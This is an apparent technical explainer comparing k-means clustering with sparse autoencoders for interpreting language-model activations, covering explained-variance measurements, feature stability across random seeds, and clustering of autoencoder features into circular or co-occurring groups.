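With six properties of ten values each, there are a million combinations but only 60 directions. A collection of a million activations would have one example of each combination on average, so k-means would have nothing to average. Each direction would still occur in about 100,000 activations, which is plenty to estimate it from.

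### From K-SVD to sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also learns a dictionary, but it does not search for the best combination of elements. It computes all the feature strengths in one step:

$$f(x) = \sigma(Wx + c) ,$$

where $W$ and $c$ are learned and $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero. In the top-k design, $\sigma$ keeps a fixed number of the strongest responses. Skipping the search saves a lot of computation on billions of activations, though the result may be a worse combination than a search would find.

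*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that a top-k autoencoder still divides activation space into cells. Activations in a cell share the same active features, and their reconstruction varies linearly within the cell. K-means is simpler because its reconstruction is constant within each cell. With 16,384 features and two active at a time, a top-k autoencoder could have about 134 million cells, but their reconstructions would all use pairs from the same 16,384 directions.

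Sharing directions limits accuracy. Budd and colleagues prove that the most accurate method of this general kind gives each cell its own mean and its own principal components, much as a mixture of factor analysers does. In a small demonstration with 100 points from three clusters in the plane, top-k autoencoders had a lower error than k-means but a higher one than k-means with one principal direction added per cluster. But a feature in a sparse autoencoder uses the same direction wherever it appears, so one description can cover all its uses.

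A researcher can also use a method between these two. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained top-k autoencoders with deliberately small dictionaries on activations for whole sentences of a model's reasoning, and treated them as a clustering method. The size of the dictionary set the number of reasoning mechanisms, and the number of active features limited how many could be present in one sentence. A researcher can read such a small dictionary in full, and a sentence can still belong to several groups.

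### How much variance does each method explain?

Heimersheim (2025) compared k-means with sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M in a weekend experiment. The 72% figure mentioned earlier comes from the same experiment. The autoencoders came from a public benchmark suite and had about 4,000 or 16,000 features. The experiment also tested keeping the top principal components and clustering what remained. The table gives the corrected explained variance for two layers, with layers numbered from 0.

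| Method | Elements per activation | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, K = 4,096 | 1 | 85.7% | 72.0% |
| K-means, K = 16,384 | 1 | 87.4% | 75.1% |
| 10 components and k-means, 16,384 elements in all | 11 | 90.1% | 78.8% |
| 100 components and k-means, 16,384 elements in all | 101 | 95.0% | 87.7% |

Many of the autoencoders explained over 90%, but they used far more elements per activation. K-means did about as well as the simpler designs and worse than the better ones. Heimersheim concluded that the result was not evidence for or against sparse autoencoders.

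The first version of the comparison was more favourable to k-means. It reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance and that only autoencoders with more than 100 active features could match it. Part of the problem was the failure to subtract the mean, mentioned earlier, which inflated the k-means figures by 3 to 8 percentage points. The larger error was that the k-means and autoencoder figures used different definitions of unexplained variance:

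$$U_A = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2} , \qquad U_B = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \frac{\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2} ,$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. The k-means figures used $U_A$, the conventional definition, while the benchmark used $U_B$, which gives every activation equal weight.

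The two definitions can give very different results when there are outliers. In the earlier example, one activation in a hundred lies 50 times as far from the mean as the rest. A method that reproduces this outlier perfectly and replaces everything else with the mean explains 96% of the variance by the first definition and 1% by the second. Heimersheim found that the two values were roughly proportional across the autoencoders tested, but that the ratio between them was different at each layer.

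Outliers are a concern because the code kept every token position, including the first. K-means could reach most of its score with a few centroids along the model's dominant direction, so the table is weak evidence of how well k-means represents ordinary tokens.

Another researcher tried to reproduce the Pythia-70M result and got only 60%, or 72% with Heimersheim's original formula. On GPT-2, the same researcher found that k-means with 3,072 centroids explained about 87% of the variance, while an autoencoder with 32 active features explained about 95%. In an earlier attempt, an autoencoder with only four active features did about as well as k-means. These were also quick checks, but they suggest that k-means is a strong baseline and that several labels per activation improve on it.

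Heimersheim also reported a tentative figure of 70% to 85% for k-means on random data, from code that nobody had checked. If the random points came from a round normal distribution, this figure cannot be right for new data, because the rate-distortion bound described earlier is 3.7%. It would be plausible if the random data had the same uneven spread as the activations. A proper control would use normally distributed points with the same covariance as the activations, and would show how much of the k-means score depends on the activations being clustered.

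Even an accurate figure for explained variance would not show which method better captures what the model uses. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) recommends putting the reconstruction back into the model and measuring the model's predictions. In that paper, doing this to GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The Pythia-70M comparison did not include this test.

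One reply to the comparison, based on impression rather than measurement, was that k-means might suit small models unusually well because their features seem to be mostly about individual tokens. One label per activation may then be enough, whereas an activation in a larger model may belong to many groups. Shafran and colleagues found that regions stayed broad in Llama-3.1-8B but narrowed to single tokens in Gemma-2-2B, which is consistent with this idea, although the two models also differ in design. Repeating the comparison on several sizes of Pythia, without the outliers, would test the idea directly.

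### Do sparse autoencoders solve the problem?

Sparse autoencoders can separate properties that k-means combines, but training them to use few features can make them behave more like k-means. In the example with three properties, at least three dictionaries reproduce every activation exactly. In the table, every dictionary element is assumed to have length 1.

| Dictionary | Elements | Active per activation | Sum of strengths |
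|---|---|---|---|
| One element per value | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| One per pair of values of two properties, and one per value of the third | 110 | 2 | 2.41 |
| One per combination | 1,000 | 1 | 1.73 |

Training usually penalises either the number of active features or the sum of their strengths. Both penalties favour the dictionary with 1,000 elements, which gives the same groups as k-means. The larger dictionary would not help a top-k autoencoder with three active features in this example, but it would help if activations had more than three properties.

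Real autoencoders show related effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) summarises earlier findings that a feature in a small autoencoder can split into several more specific features in a larger one. A general feature can also stay inactive on some of its cases because a more specific feature covers them, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a separate feature for "lion" already includes that information. Someone who used the general feature to find such words would miss "lion".

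Dictionary size therefore affects the features the way K affects clusters, and there may be no correct size. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) varied the strength of the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The curve had no bend that would mark one decomposition as correct, much like the k-means error curves for Gemma-2-2B.

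#### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both for the direction that detects the feature and for the one that reconstructs it. Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Even when they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

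Autoencoders with a penalty on the sum of feature strengths were more consistent than top-k ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 found that smaller autoencoders of that kind shared over 90% of their features. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

A newer study suggests that the unstable features matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly all runs, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. The smaller dictionary may partly explain why the 75% figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's.

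Gerasimov and colleagues then removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones from the reconstructions, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the explained variance and the model's predictions. Descriptions of the unstable features also tended to be about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable features.

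Their explanation is that different runs often find the same subspace but divide it along different directions. Two random directions in a ten-dimensional subspace typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, so they would not count as a match. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one run worked almost as well on another, which supports this explanation. But the unstable features had an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they cover, of about 60% of the full dimension, and some agreement between subspaces that large is to be expected.

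A researcher can train several autoencoders and keep the features that recur. When Gerasimov and colleagues built new autoencoders from the most stable features and trained them briefly, they explained about as much variance as ordinary ones. The same approach works for k-means clusters, but the studies comparing random seeds did not include k-means, so it is unclear which method is more reproducible.

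#### Features that are hard to name

Many features are no easier to describe than a mixed cluster. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature in their Pythia-160M autoencoders, then tested whether the description could be used to distinguish 100 texts where the feature was active from 100 where it was not. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62.

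Features that appeared in more runs tended to score higher, but some that appeared in only one run had excellent descriptions. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87. A clear description therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur. It also doesn't show that the model learned the feature, since autoencoders trained on random models can produce features that are easy to describe.

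A sparse autoencoder can also miss variation that is spread over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses activations of the form

$$h = a v_1 + b g ,$$

where $v_1$ is a stable direction and $g$ is random variation spread evenly over many others. To add numbers, suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and there are 100 other directions. The variation is then about as long as the stable part, but its strength along any one direction is typically only 0.1. If the autoencoder has a feature for each direction and ignores strengths below 0.3, it will usually keep the stable direction and nothing else. The result is much like a k-means centroid, which also keeps what the members share and discards how they differ.

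### Clustering the features instead of the activations

A researcher can combine the two methods by training a sparse autoencoder and then clustering its features. The autoencoder separates the properties of each activation, and the clustering groups features that describe the same thing.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) used this approach to look for features that need more than one direction. Days of the week are a good candidate because they form a cycle. A circle needs two dimensions, but an autoencoder trained to keep few features active tends to learn many directions around the circle rather than two that it must combine. Neighboring directions have high cosine similarity, so they are easy to cluster.

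The procedure has three steps:

1. Link every pair of dictionary directions whose cosine similarity is above a threshold, and treat each connected group as a cluster. Spectral clustering is an alternative.
2. Reconstruct each activation using only the features in one cluster, and skip activations where none of them are active.
3. Plot the reconstructions along their principal components, or use automatic tests to check whether the pattern really needs more than one dimension.

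In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this method found circles on which the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in the right order. The circles were usually in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the features were active. Engels and colleagues also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

A k-means map of activations would be unlikely to show the circle of days directly. K-means might give each day its own cluster, but it would not show that the seven clusters belong together, and other properties of the text would also affect the distances between them. Subtracting everything outside the relevant features removes those properties. However, the method depends on the autoencoder having found enough directions around the circle, and a chain of similar features could link unrelated ones, as in other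 methods based on connected groups.

#### Features that occur together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, clustered features by when they were active rather than by direction. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 layer-12 features were active in each block of 256 tokens. To measure how often two features occurred together, they used several statistics, including the phi coefficient (the correlation between two yes-or-no variables). They then grouped the features with spectral clustering.

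With two clusters, one contained features for code and mathematics and the other features for English text. Adding a third cluster mainly split the English features into those for short messages and dialogue and those for long scientific papers. Features that occurred together also tended to have similar directions. Agreement between clusters based on co-occurrence and those based on direction was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. That rules out chance, but with thousands of features even a modest relationship can be highly significant.

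Features that often occur together need not have similar meanings. For example, features for closing brackets and for the word "import" could end up in the same cluster because both are common in code. These clusters are useful for finding the broad kinds of text a model distinguishes, but they would look mixed to someone who expected every feature in a cluster to have the same meaning.

### Is meaning in regions or directions?

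The choice between k-means and sparse autoencoders depends partly on how models represent meaning. K-means is a natural fit if an activation's meaning comes from the region it lies in, but a single cluster label will always discard some of the meaning if it comes from directions that add together. Heimersheim noted that the idea of meaning coming from regions would be a major departure from the usual assumptions of interpretability research.

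The best evidence for regions comes from Shafran and colleagues' mixture model. The means of its regions located continents, languages and countries better than sparse autoencoders did, though the setup of the comparison favoured the mixture model. The directions of variation also differed between regions, which is hard to explain if every activation is a sum of directions from one shared list.

Janiak and colleagues' stable regions also support this view, because we might expect a model that responds only to directions to change its output more gradually. But a point halfway between two activations contains both sets of features at half strength. Ordinary text may rarely produce that combination, so the plateaus and jumps could reflect how the model handles unusual inputs.

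However, clusters missed the moral categories that linear probes found in OLMo-2 7B, and the mixture's region means lost much of the information about where the correct answer appeared in multiple-choice questions. In both cases, much of the information seems to lie in directions that region labels don't capture.

Engels and colleagues provide evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circular representations to solve problems such as adding a number of days to a day of the week. Their evidence includes interventions on the circles in both models. A circle is not a single direction, so the result counts against the simplest version of the directional view. It still supports the idea that an activation is a sum of separate parts, each in its own small subspace.

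The two views differ on whether a direction keeps its meaning across regions. If it does, the step from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern. Li and colleagues looked for such patterns in Gemma-2-2B by applying k-means to the differences between pairs of vectors. They first searched autoencoder features and found mostly noise. In early-layer activations, other properties such as word length obscured the pattern, and removing them made the steps much closer to parallel. However, their removal method selects the dimensions that best separate the known groups, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

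A researcher could run a similar test on a k-means map of Pythia-70M. Within one cluster, they would subtract the average activation in English text from the average in French text, then do the same in another cluster and compare the two differences. A cosine similarity near 1 would be evidence that the clusters share a direction for French, while one near 0 would be evidence that each cluster has its own.

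The test needs large samples because noise can make identical directions look different. Suppose the true difference between the languages is the same vector of length 2 in both clusters, and the activations have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 512 dimensions. The expected cosine similarity between the measured differences is only about 0.28 with 100 activations per language in each cluster, compared with 0.98 with 10,000. The researcher should therefore also split each cluster in half and compare the differences measured in the two halves, which shows how similar they would look if the direction were the same.
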